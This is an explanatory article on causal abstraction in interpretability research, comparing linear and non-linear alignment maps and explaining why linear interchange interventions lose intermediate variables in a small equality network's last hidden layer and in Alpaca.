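# Linear and Non-Linear Alignment Maps in Causal Abstraction: Why Linear Maps Lose Variables in Deeper Layers

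## How alignment maps connect an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone with access to a network can print every weight and intermediate number, but the numbers alone don't give a human reader an explanation. An algorithm such as "check whether the first two objects match, check whether the last two match, then compare the two answers" is easy to follow, but may have nothing to do with what the network does. To test the algorithm, a researcher changes one of its intermediate quantities, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether both now give the same output.

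Finding the corresponding change is difficult because neurons aren't labelled with what they represent, such as whether the first two objects match. The researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's internal numbers in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to the quantity in question. Most researchers use linear maps, which are essentially rotations. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps find the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the first hidden layer but not in the last, while non-linear maps, which can also bend the space, find them in every layer. However, flexible non-linear maps also succeed on networks with random weights that never learned the task, so it is unclear whether their success is evidence that a network implements the algorithm.

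### Interventions on an algorithm and on a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer holds one number per neuron, and the vector of these numbers is the layer's activations on the current input. To compute the next layer's activations, the network multiplies the current ones by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Any hidden layer divides the network into a part that turns the input into that layer's activations and a part, called the readout, that turns those activations into the output.

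In this literature, an algorithm is a hypothesis about how a network solves its task, written as named variables and the rules that compute each from the others. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a directed graph without cycles, running from the inputs through inner variables, called high-level variables, to the output. Several algorithms can usually solve the same task. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. Another computes only the first equality and leaves the rest to the final step. A third copies the first object and leaves the whole computation to the final step. All three give the same output for every input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

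An interchange intervention runs a system on a base input but replaces one of its internal values with the value from a source input. Suppose the base is A, B, C, D, where neither pair matches, and the source is E, E, F, F, where both do. The correct answer to each is "true". If we copy the variable "the first two inputs are equal" from source to base, the first pair counts as matching and the second still does not, so the algorithm's output becomes "false". A network that repeated its usual answer to either input would get this wrong.

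In the network, the intervention replaces part of a layer's activations on the base with the same part of its activations on the source, and the readout then runs as usual. The talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* stresses that the inserted values are ones the network produces on some input, which separates this intervention from others, such as adding noise or a steering vector (a fixed vector that pushes the output in a chosen direction).

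Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the exact condition for abstraction. Let τ translate network states into algorithm states. The algorithm A abstracts the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Researchers usually test a weaker version that covers only interventions with values from real inputs. Even that rarely holds perfectly, so they report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary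 accuracy.

### A network of two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for an alignment map with a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is logical AND: given two inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), output "true" only if both are 1. The algorithm has two high-level variables, V₁ and V₂, which simply hold the first and the second input, and it outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network has two hidden neurons whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

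H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It then adds the two activations and a bias of −1.8, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero. It gets all four inputs right.

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

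Matching H₁ to V₁ and H₂ to V₂ fails, because the same intervention can give different outputs in the algorithm and the network. Suppose the base input is [0, 1] and the source input is [1, 1]. Copying V₁ from source to base makes V₁ true in the algorithm. V₂ is already true, so the output is "true". Copying H₁ in the network changes it to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false".

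But the first input also contributes 0.34 to the second neuron, and the swap did not replace that contribution. The resulting pair of activations, (0.60, 0.94), occurs on no input, although each value occurs separately on some input.

Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap fixes this. The new coordinates, Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ and Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂, equal the two inputs exactly, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying Y₁ from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which converts back to neuron activations of (0.60, 1.28), the same activations the network produces on the input [1, 1]. The total is 0.08 and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. Under this rotation, every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%.

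The wrong alignment scores surprisingly well across all sixteen combinations of base and source. Copying H₁ fails only on the combination above, for an IIA of 15 in 16, or 94%. Even with no swap, the network matches the algorithm on 12 of 16. An IIA figure therefore means little without the score a useless intervention would get on the same task. For hierarchical equality, that score is about 50%.

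Geiger and colleagues conclude that the first, negative result was spurious because it came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The same reasoning applies to rotations. If every rotation fails at some layer, the variable may be missing there, or it may be encoded in coordinates that no rotation can produce.

### Identity, linear and non-linear maps

An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations h into the same number of new coordinates. It must be invertible so that the altered coordinates can be converted back into activations for the network. The intervention size is the number of new coordinates assigned to one high-level variable. The intervention computes φ(h) for the base and the source, replaces the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of φ, each based on a different assumption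 about how networks encode information.

The identity map, φ(h) = h, leaves the activations unchanged, so swapping a variable's value means swapping whole neurons. This makes sense only if each variable has its own neurons, an idea known as the privileged bases hypothesis. The map has nothing to train, so the search only has to pick neurons. Sutter and colleagues add them one at a time for each variable, each time choosing the neuron that most improves the match with the algorithm.

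A linear map multiplies the activations by an invertible matrix, most often a rotation R. Here the whole intervention collapses into a short formula. Write h_b and h_s for the base and source activations and Π for the operation that keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero. The new activations are

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)Rh_b + ΠRh_s] = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P = RᵀΠR.

P projects onto a subspace, such as a line or a plane, that is the same for every pair of inputs. A linear intervention takes the difference between source and base, keeps the part that lies in this subspace, and adds it to the base. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Parasite Features* that some researchers allow any invertible matrix instead of a rotation, which is somewhat more expressive. A rotation makes the projection perpendicular, so an intervention of size one measures the difference along a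 direction and adds it along that same direction, whereas a general matrix allows the two directions to differ.

Non-linear maps do not require a variable to occupy a fixed subspace. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible network (RevNet), which splits its vector into two halves, adds to one half a learned function of the other, and repeats this with the roles exchanged. Subtraction undoes each step, so the inverse is exact however complicated the learned functions are. Adding layers or widening them makes the map more flexible. For example, suppose a layer stores one variable as a point's distance from the centre of a plane and another as its angle. Swapping along any line disturbs both variables, and swapping the whole plane replaces both. In polar coordinates, which are a non-linear re-expression of the same plane, distance is a separate coordinate, so one can swap it without changing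 the angle. The corresponding assumption, the non-linear representation hypothesis, is that networks may store information in such curved arrangements.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption behind linear maps is older than their use in causal abstraction. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues observed that in the word vectors of an early language model, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman", as if gender were a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which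 covers only some. The strong version has known counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because any counterexample can be treated as a feature it doesn't cover.

Linear alignment maps can handle some apparent counterexamples. A circle, for instance, lies in a plane, so a rotation can capture all of it with an intervention size of two, though not with a single direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a related point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that linearity does not require a feature to be one-dimensional, and they regard the hypothesis as a family of different claims that share a name. A linear map would fail on the arrangement in the polar example, where two variables occupy the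 same plane and only a curved coordinate separates them.

Whether a variable looks linear also depends on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues recount work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on games of Othello. Linear classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones in the network's activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the same activations to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want any claim of linearity to name the model, layer, feature and data it concerns. Naming the layer is important here because a single network appears linear at one layer and not at another.

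The theory of causal abstraction does not require alignment maps to be linear. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis too restrictive to build into the theory, and would leave the question of whether it is true to experiment. If it is true, rotations will be enough, and if not, some variables will need non-linear maps. But such experiments provide little evidence once the maps are flexible enough, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm.

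### Distributed alignment search

Before 2023, researchers looked for alignments by testing one group of neurons after another. That year, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead finds alignments with gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train networks.

The researcher starts with a network that already solves the task and writes down an algorithm to test. DAS does not determine which layer to examine or how many new coordinates each high-level variable gets, so in practice the researcher tries several options for each. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to language models, still lists the manual search over intervention size as a limitation of the standard method.

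Next the researcher builds a set of training examples. Each consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable or variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. Because the algorithm is fully known, the researcher can get this output simply by running it.

Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the base and the source through the network up to the chosen layer.
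2. Apply the current map to both sets of activations.
3. Overwrite the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source.
4. Apply the inverse map and let the readout finish the computation.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust the map to shrink the difference.

Training updates only the map. The error signal passes back through the readout to reach it, but the network's weights stay frozen. The result is the trained map's IIA. Geiger and colleagues reported it for their learned alignments on the training examples themselves, while Sutter and colleagues used a separate test set, which is safer when maps are flexible enough to memorise the training examples.

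The map is trained only on whether the final output is right, not on the value of the high-level variable. A map therefore succeeds if its coordinates make the frozen readout respond correctly, and a low error counts as evidence that those coordinates hold the variable. This inference is at least plausible for a rotation, which has limited ways to produce the right response, whereas a RevNet has far more.

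### Reading a variable and controlling it

An older tool for finding variables inside networks is the probe, a classifier trained to predict a variable from a layer's activations, using examples labelled with the variable's value. It never changes the network's behaviour. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a feature as having two sides: the values it takes on different inputs, and the effect those values have on the output. A probe tests only the first. An alignment map must capture both, because in an interchange intervention the coordinates must take the right value from the source and then change the output as the algorithm specifies.

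In the AND network, a probe can predict the first input perfectly from the neuron H₁, even though swapping H₁ failed. H₁ is 0.94 or 0.60 when the first input is 1, and 0 or −0.34 when it is 0, so a threshold at 0.3 classifies all four inputs correctly. The rotated coordinate Y₁ also predicts the first input perfectly, and swapping it works. Because the two probes are equally accurate, their accuracy doesn't show which direction carries the variable to the output.

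*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes how to turn a probe into an alignment map by making the probe's direction the first of the new coordinates. The resulting map needs testing like any other, and Yao and colleagues explain why it may not pass. A probe's weights and a shift in activations are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the activations h become Ah, a shift v becomes Av, whereas the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Treating the weights as a shift therefore assumes a choice of geometry that the network does not supply.

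Experiments have found evidence of the same gap in trained language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into many features and ranks them twice, by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features that probes relied on did not cause the model's behaviour, although some did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly argues that a successful probe shows only that a concept is decodable, and that calling the concept encoded also requires knowing that the model uses it.

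The distinction matters for what "failing in deep layers" means, because the best-known early finding about linear methods and depth is that linear probes do better in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes at many points in ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, to predict the class of the image. They compared the probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. Probe error was 99% at the raw input and fell almost without interruption through the layers, to 31% after the last block.

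Later layers did not gain information, since a layer can only contain information about the input that was already in the layer before it. Alain and Bengio argue that training pushes the last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable because the network ends in a linear classifier. Earlier layers become more separable as a by-product.

That pressure applies to the class label, which is the network's output, but not to a high-level variable such as "the first two inputs are equal", which the network may need only while computing that output. So linear probes can read the label better in deeper layers even though linear alignment maps lose intermediate variables in the last hidden layer. The alignment maps also face a harder test, because the readout must respond correctly when the map is used to change the variable.

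## The equality network under linear maps

Psychologists have long used hierarchical equality to test relational reasoning, the ability to compare relations between objects as well as the objects themselves. Geiger and colleagues made it the first trial of DAS because it has an obvious solution with two intermediate steps and a small network can learn it perfectly. Part of the drop in IIA between that network's first and last hidden layers follows mathematically from the linear readout after the last hidden layer. No linear swap before that readout can reliably produce the comparison the algorithm requires.

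### The task, the network and three algorithms

The four objects are x₁ to x₄, and the correct answer is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). Each object is a vector of four random numbers, so the network receives sixteen numbers. Two objects are equal only if all four of their numbers match. The researchers tested the network on vectors that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising objects.

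The network has three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each and uses the ReLU, a non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero. Geiger and colleagues trained it on 1.92 million examples until it answered every test example correctly, and they also examined a version with 32 neurons per layer. Sutter and colleagues later trained their own sixteen-neuron networks on about a million examples and reached over 99% accuracy.

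Both papers test the same three algorithms. The both-equalities algorithm has two high-level variables, V₁ = (x₁ = x₂) and V₂ = (x₃ = x₄). The left-equality algorithm has only V₁, and the first-argument algorithm has only a copy of x₁.

Suppose a researcher copies V₁ from a source input into a base input. Under either equality algorithm, the output should then be "true" exactly when the source's first pair and the base's second pair are alike (both match or both differ). An intervention that does nothing leaves the network's usual answer to the base unchanged, which is still right whenever the first pairs of the source and base are alike. If pairs match half the time, a map whose interventions do nothing therefore scores 50%.

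### IIA layer by layer

The table gives the IIA that Geiger and colleagues measured. The ranges cover interventions on 1, 2 and 8 coordinates per variable at width 16, and on 2, 4 and 16 at width 32. The last two rows come from a search that swapped blocks of neighbouring neurons without rotation.

| Algorithm and map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, rotation, width 16 | 88–100% | 51–57% | 50% |
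| Both equalities, rotation, width 32 | 93–99% | 63–67% | 49–53% |
| Left equality, rotation, width 16 | 85–90% | 54–56% | 50% |
| Left equality, rotation, width 32 | 92–99% | 65% | 50% |
| First argument, rotation, width 16 | 50–52% | 52–53% | 50–51% |
| First argument, rotation, width 32 | 49–52% | 55% | 52% |
| Both equalities, whole neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Left equality, whole neurons | 64% | 64% | 57% |

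In layer one, rotations find the two equalities almost perfectly at the larger intervention sizes, but in layer three they do no better than a useless map. Most of the loss happens by layer two, particularly in the narrower network. The first-argument algorithm never gets far above 50%, so a linear map cannot swap the first object alone in any layer.

Rotation clearly matters in layer one. Blocks of neurons reached 60% for both equalities. Geiger and colleagues also tested the neurons closest to the learned rotation, which need not be neighbours, and these reached 73%. The network spreads each equality over many neurons, and most directions of the learned rotation do not align with individual neurons.

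The percentages for rotations are the best the search found, and better rotations may exist. Any rotation that aligns both equalities also aligns left equality, so the 100% for both equalities in layer one implies that left equality could have scored about as high at the same size, if the two searches used the same trained network. The search for left equality alone stopped at 90%. In layer three, blocks of neurons reached 57% for left equality and rotations reached 50%, although choosing neurons is a special case of choosing a rotation. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point affects where the search ends, so they report the best of three runs. A low IIA from DAS is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since it can reflect a failed search instead of a missing variable.

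Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, training each map on 1.28 million interventions and scoring it on 10,000 new ones. Under linear maps, IIA for both equality algorithms again fell substantially in layer three, and the first-argument algorithm again stayed near 50%. The fall therefore does not depend on using one particular trained network or on scoring maps on their own training examples. Identity maps, which swap whole neurons, generally did worst. The fall in layer three disappeared when RevNets replaced the linear maps.

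### What layer one holds

IIA could be high in layer one simply because the subspace that DAS found for V₁ stores both x₁ and x₂. Swapping that subspace would replace both objects, and so determine whether they match, even if the network had not compared them yet.

To check this, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace for V₁, looking for a part half the size of that subspace that behaved like a copy of x₁. Its IIA was 50 or 51% in every setting. They concluded that the network encodes an abstract relation of equality and not the identities of the two objects. In the same paper, the test gave the opposite result for the language model BERT, where a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another split almost perfectly into representations of the two words.

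The negative result is evidence against the subspace storing the objects themselves, but the subspace could store the difference between them rather than a truth value. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a tutorial with code, Geiger sets the weights of a network by hand so that it solves the same task for objects a, b, c and d. The neurons in its first layer compute the positive parts of a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c. Swapping the neurons for a and b gives an IIA of 100%, even though they record the size and direction of the difference between a and b, not just whether the two match. These neurons don't identify the objects, and the network tests for a match only later.

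The trained network may work similarly to the hand-built design. For objects of four numbers, the hand-built design needs eight neurons per pair, and the trained network of width sixteen reached 100% IIA at an intervention size of eight. With a single coordinate, the IIA was 88%, even though one coordinate would be enough to store a truth value.

A rotation can isolate such a difference even in the raw input, because subtraction is linear. Suppose each object is a single number, the base pair is (3, 3) and the source pair is (1, 2). Changing coordinates to the sum and difference of each pair is a rotation, apart from scale and sign. The base has a sum of 6 and a difference of 0, and the source has a difference of −1. Replacing the base's difference with the source's while keeping the base's sum gives (2.5, 3.5). The swap therefore makes the base pair unequal, like the source, without any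 computation by the network.

In their formulas, Sutter and colleagues define layer one as a weight matrix times the input, before any ReLU. The network cannot have computed the truth value of an equality at that point, because no linear function of the input equals that truth value. A high IIA at layer one in the replication therefore shows that intervening on a subspace of that layer can control whether the network treats a pair as matching, but not that the network has already computed whether the pair matches.

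### The limit set by a linear readout

The possible effects of a swap in layer three depend on what the network computes afterwards. In the formulas of Geiger and colleagues, a layer's activations are the values after its ReLU, and a linear step then turns those of layer three into two scores, one for "true" and one for "false". The released code matches these formulas. The network in Geiger's tutorial has three blocks, each a linear step followed by a ReLU, and then a linear layer called "score". The tutorial's interventions act on the output of a block, after the ReLU. Sutter and colleagues define activations as the values before the ReLU, but their formula for the output also applies a weight matrix directly to layer three. The readout after layer three is therefore linear as both papers write it. The final softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing which is larger.

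Neither paper derives what follows from this, but the derivation needs only the formula for a linear intervention and some addition. Subtract the score for "false" from the score for "true". The result is a single number, w·h + c, where w is a vector of weights and c a constant, and the network outputs "true" when this number is above zero. A linear intervention replaces the base's activations h_b with h_b + P(h_s − h_b). The score becomes

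w·Ph_s + [w·(h_b − Ph_b) + c] = S + B.

S depends only on the source and B only on the base. Write S₁ for the source part when the source's first pair matches and S₀ when it doesn't. Likewise, write B₁ for the base part when the base's second pair matches and B₀ when it doesn't. The output should be "true" if the two truth values are equal and "false" otherwise, so four inequalities must hold:

S₁ + B₁ > 0  
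S₀ + B₀ > 0  
S₁ + B₀ < 0  
S₀ + B₁ < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives S₁ + S₀ + B₁ + B₀ > 0, and adding the last two gives S₁ + S₀ + B₁ + B₀ < 0. Both cannot be true, so at least one of the four swaps gives the wrong output. Any three of the inequalities can hold together. For example, S₁ = B₁ = 1 and S₀ = B₀ = −2 satisfy all but the second. For the same reason, a single linear unit cannot compute "exactly one of these two is true".

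In a real network, S and B also vary between inputs of the same kind, but some interventions still fail. For any two sources, one with a matching first pair and one without, and any two bases, one with a matching second pair and one without, at least one of the four swaps between them fails. If source and base are independent and the four combinations are equally common, averaging over all such sets of four inputs shows that at least a quarter of interventions fail, so IIA is at most 75%. If some combinations are rarer, the upper limit is 100% minus the share of the rarest.

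The ceiling also applies to the both-equalities algorithm. Swapping only V₁ or only V₂ leads to the same four inequalities. When both are swapped, their values come from different sources, and the score becomes a sum of three parts, one from the base and one from each source. For any fixed base, the base's part is constant, and the parts from the two sources lead to the same conflict.

Sutter and colleagues made each pair match half the time, which makes the combinations equally common if they drew base and source independently. Geiger and colleagues mention only balancing the two output labels, so their ceiling may differ somewhat, but all of their layer-three figures are still well below 75%.

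### A last layer with two coordinates

We can't infer from the limit whether the layer contains V₁. If we code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, the answer is the product of V₁ and V₂, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Suppose the last layer holds exactly two numbers, the answer and V₁, and the readout uses only the answer.

A linear probe can read V₁ from this layer without error, but swapping V₁ has no effect because the readout does not use that coordinate. The network still gives its answer for the base input. Swapping the answer coordinate, with or without V₁, makes the network give its answer for the source input instead. All three swaps produce the right output only half the time.

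Other linear maps score higher. A rotation can swap along a direction between the two axes. At 60 degrees from the answer's axis, this gives the correct output for 10 of the 16 combinations of base and source, or 62.5%, and no rotation does better. A general invertible matrix can reach the ceiling of 75%. One such matrix has V₁ and the answer minus V₁ as its new coordinates, and the intervention swaps the first. The new answer is then the base's answer, minus the base's V₁, plus the source's V₁. When the base's second pair matches, the base's answer equals its V₁, so the new answer is the source's V₁, which is correct. When the second pair doesn't match, the new answer is correct half the time, which brings the average to 75%.

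If a layer held only the answer, no linear map could exceed 50%. The figures of about 50% in the trained networks are therefore weak evidence that V₁ is not cleanly available to a linear map in the last layer. The evidence is weak because the search had already missed an alignment with 57% in that layer.

Intervention size makes no difference to left equality in layer three. Under a rotation, the source contributes the dot product of Pw and h_s to the score, and swapping a single direction can produce every vector Pw that swapping a larger subspace can. Consistent with this, left equality scored 50% in layer three at all six combinations of width and intervention size. Larger sizes did help in layer one.

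The same limit applies to the hand-built network, even though its designer built it to use the both-equalities algorithm. Let p be the total difference between the first two objects and q the total difference between the last two, so a pair matches when its total is zero. The second hidden layer, which is the last, holds four numbers: the positive part of p − q, the positive part of q − p, p, and q. The readout adds the first two, subtracts 0.999999 times each of the others, and outputs "false" if the result is above zero, apart from a tiny tolerance.

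Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1. Its last hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 1), the result is 0.000001, and the output is correctly "false". The source has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Copying V₁ from source to base should change the output to "true", because neither pair would then match. The natural neurons to copy are the first and third, which are active in the source because its first pair differs. The base becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), the result is 0.000002, and the output is still "false". On a real input with p = q = 1, the first two neurons would both be zero. These neurons hold the result of a comparison computed before the swap, and copying activations cannot recompute it.

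A network can therefore have a low IIA in its last hidden layer and still solve the task exactly as the algorithm describes. The same network has an IIA of 100% one layer earlier, where a ReLU still follows.

### Why layer two is different

The limit doesn't apply to layers one and two because the network still applies ReLUs after them. Two ReLU units are enough to compare truth values coded as +1 and −1. One computes the positive part of V₁ + V₂ and the other computes the positive part of −V₁ − V₂. Their sum is 2 if the values agree and 0 if they don't, and a linear readout can turn that sum into the right answer. If layer two held V₁ and V₂ in separate directions and layer three contained such units, a linear swap in layer two could work every time.

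The trained networks of Geiger and colleagues nevertheless reached an IIA of only 51 to 57% in layer two at width 16, and 63 to 67% at width 32. The linear readout cannot explain this. These networks may finish the comparison early. The hand-built network needs only two hidden layers, so a network with three could complete the comparison in layer two and use layer three just to pass on the answer. The wider network has more room to keep the separate equalities as well, which may be why its layer-two IIA is higher. Two networks trained on the same task could also finish the comparison at different depths.

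### Three readings of the drop

The simplest explanation is that the network stops representing V₁ and V₂ once it has combined them into the answer. Training rewards only the correct answer, so it gives the network no incentive to keep them after that point. Linear maps would then fail because little information about either variable remains.

Taken literally, as a claim that the information is gone, this is false for the networks of Sutter and colleagues. They ran 1.28 million inputs through a trained network, in ten repetitions with different random seeds, and no two inputs produced the same activations in any hidden layer. In principle, then, the activations of layer three still determine everything about the input, including V₁. But information can survive in differences too small for the network to use. Sutter and colleagues also measured the smallest distance between activations for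 different kinds of input pairs:

| Input pairs compared | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same V₁ and same V₂ | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| V₁ or V₂ differs | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Answers differ | 0.024 | 0.089 |

The middle row includes all the input pairs in the bottom row, so its smaller distances must come mostly from inputs with the same answer but different variables. For example, two inputs are both "true" if both pairs of objects match in one and neither pair matches in the other. Two inputs are both "false" if only the first pair matches in one and only the second pair matches in the other. Between layers one and three, the smallest distance between inputs with different answers nearly quadruples, while that between inputs with different variables grows by only about a third. This is what one would expect if the network mostly keeps the answer and leaves a trace of the rest. The evidence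 is modest because smallest distances depend on a few extreme cases, such as unequal objects that happen to be nearly identical, and they varied a good deal between repetitions.

A second account is that the variable remains, but only non-linear coordinates can separate it from other information. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a rotation would give an imperfect IIA if a variable had such a non-linear code, but they thought the linear connections inside networks made non-linear maps unlikely to be necessary. The forum post *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring* describes a small network with such a code. The network predicts eight yes-or-no features from the output of a frozen language model. At one hidden layer, linear methods recover seven of them but do no better than chance on "country", because the layer stores it only as its XOR with "food" (whether exactly one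 of the two is present). Changing a single non-linear coordinate at that layer still flips the network's outputs.

In that network, later layers can undo the code. In the equality network, only a linear step follows layer three, so if V₁ were present there in a non-linear code, the network could not decode it and compare it with V₂. This account is therefore more plausible for layer two, which still has a ReLU after it.

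The success of RevNets in layer three does not show that the network itself compares V₁ and V₂ after that layer. In the earlier example, the layer with two coordinates holds the answer and V₁. A non-linear map can multiply them to recover V₂, then use V₁ and V₂ as its new coordinates. After V₁ is swapped, the inverse map multiplies the new V₁ by the old V₂ to get the new answer. IIA is 100%, but the inverse map has done the comparison, and the network's own readout only outputs the result.

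The remaining possibility is that V₁ stays linearly readable but no longer affects the output, as in the same two-coordinate layer. The hand-built network is a milder case because its readout still uses p. Its last layer contains p, so a threshold just above zero shows whether the first pair matches. But the readout uses p only as one term in a sum, so changing p has the same effect on the score whatever the second pair is. In the algorithm, however, V₂ determines whether a given change in V₁ should turn "false" into "true" or "true" into "false".

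Probes could help distinguish these accounts. If a linear probe found V₁ in layer three with high accuracy, the variable would still be linearly encoded there. If only a non-linear probe found it, that would favour a non-linear code or a faint trace, and the size of the differences the probe relied on would help decide between them. Neither Geiger and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues report such probes. The accounts can also be true together, for instance if the network discards most of V₁ and happens to leave the rest in a curved arrangement.

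The fall to 50% is more informative about layer two than about layer three. Even a network that kept both equalities intact in layer three, its last hidden layer, would fail at least a quarter of linear swaps there, so a poor score in that layer is no evidence against the algorithm. In layer two a perfect score was possible, and the trained networks did not come close to it.

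## Linear maps across the layers of language models

Each hidden layer of the equality network is a single vector, whereas a transformer language model has one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, can copy a variable from one position to another between layers. Researchers must therefore search for a variable at a particular site (a layer and a position), and IIA can fall with depth at one position while it rises at another.

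Linear maps lose variables at individual positions of language models as depth increases, but the variables often reappear at later tokens. At the last token, where the model produces its output, the answer tends to replace intermediate variables.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS from small networks to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item's price was between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave the price. All amounts were between 0 and 9.99 dollars. The two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors with narrower or wider gaps. With these limits, it answered 85% of prompts correctly.

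Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- The left-boundary algorithm has one high-level variable, whether the price is above the lower bound.
- The both-boundaries algorithm adds a second variable, whether the price is below the upper bound, and outputs "yes" if both are true.
- The midpoint algorithm computes the point halfway between the bounds and checks whether the price is close enough to it.
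- The bracket algorithm stores the two bounds as one interval and leaves the comparison to the final step.

Suppose the base asks whether 1.50 lies between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source asks whether 9.50 lies between 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are "no". But the source price is above its lower bound and the base price is below its upper bound, so copying the left-boundary variable from source to base should produce "yes". A map that only copied the source's answer would incorrectly produce "no".

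Alpaca's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, too many to try every intervention size in turn. Boundless DAS, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. It keeps the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and gives each variable a block of neighbouring coordinates with movable boundaries. During training the swap is only partial. Coordinate k of the base moves a fraction mₖ of the way towards its value in the source, where

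mₖ = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries and σ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fraction is near 1 well inside the block and near 0 well outside it, and β determines how gradual the change is. With boundaries at 0 and 300 and β = 50, coordinate 350 moves 27% of the way. Because the change is gradual, gradient descent can adjust the boundaries, which it couldn't do if the block had to contain a whole number of coordinates. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, and the final test rounds each fraction to 0 or 1. The block shrank to nothing in runs that found no variable, and in the others each variable kept 5 to 10% of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400.

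Wu and colleagues still searched over sites manually, training maps at seven layers, from 0 to 30 in steps of five, and at each position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They reported the best of three runs. The best IIA at any site was 90% for the left boundary and 86% for both boundaries, against about 50% with a random rotation. The 90% exceeds Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's errors. The midpoint and bracket algorithms reached 70% and 72%, but a random rotation already reached about 60% for them.

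For both boundaries, IIA at layer 10 and position 75, a token or two after the price, was 83%, compared with 53% for a random rotation. It dropped suddenly at positions 76 to 79, then was high again at the last token in the upper layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks around position 75 and layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token. Someone who tested only the tokens around the price would have seen the variables fade with depth, much as they do in the equality network.

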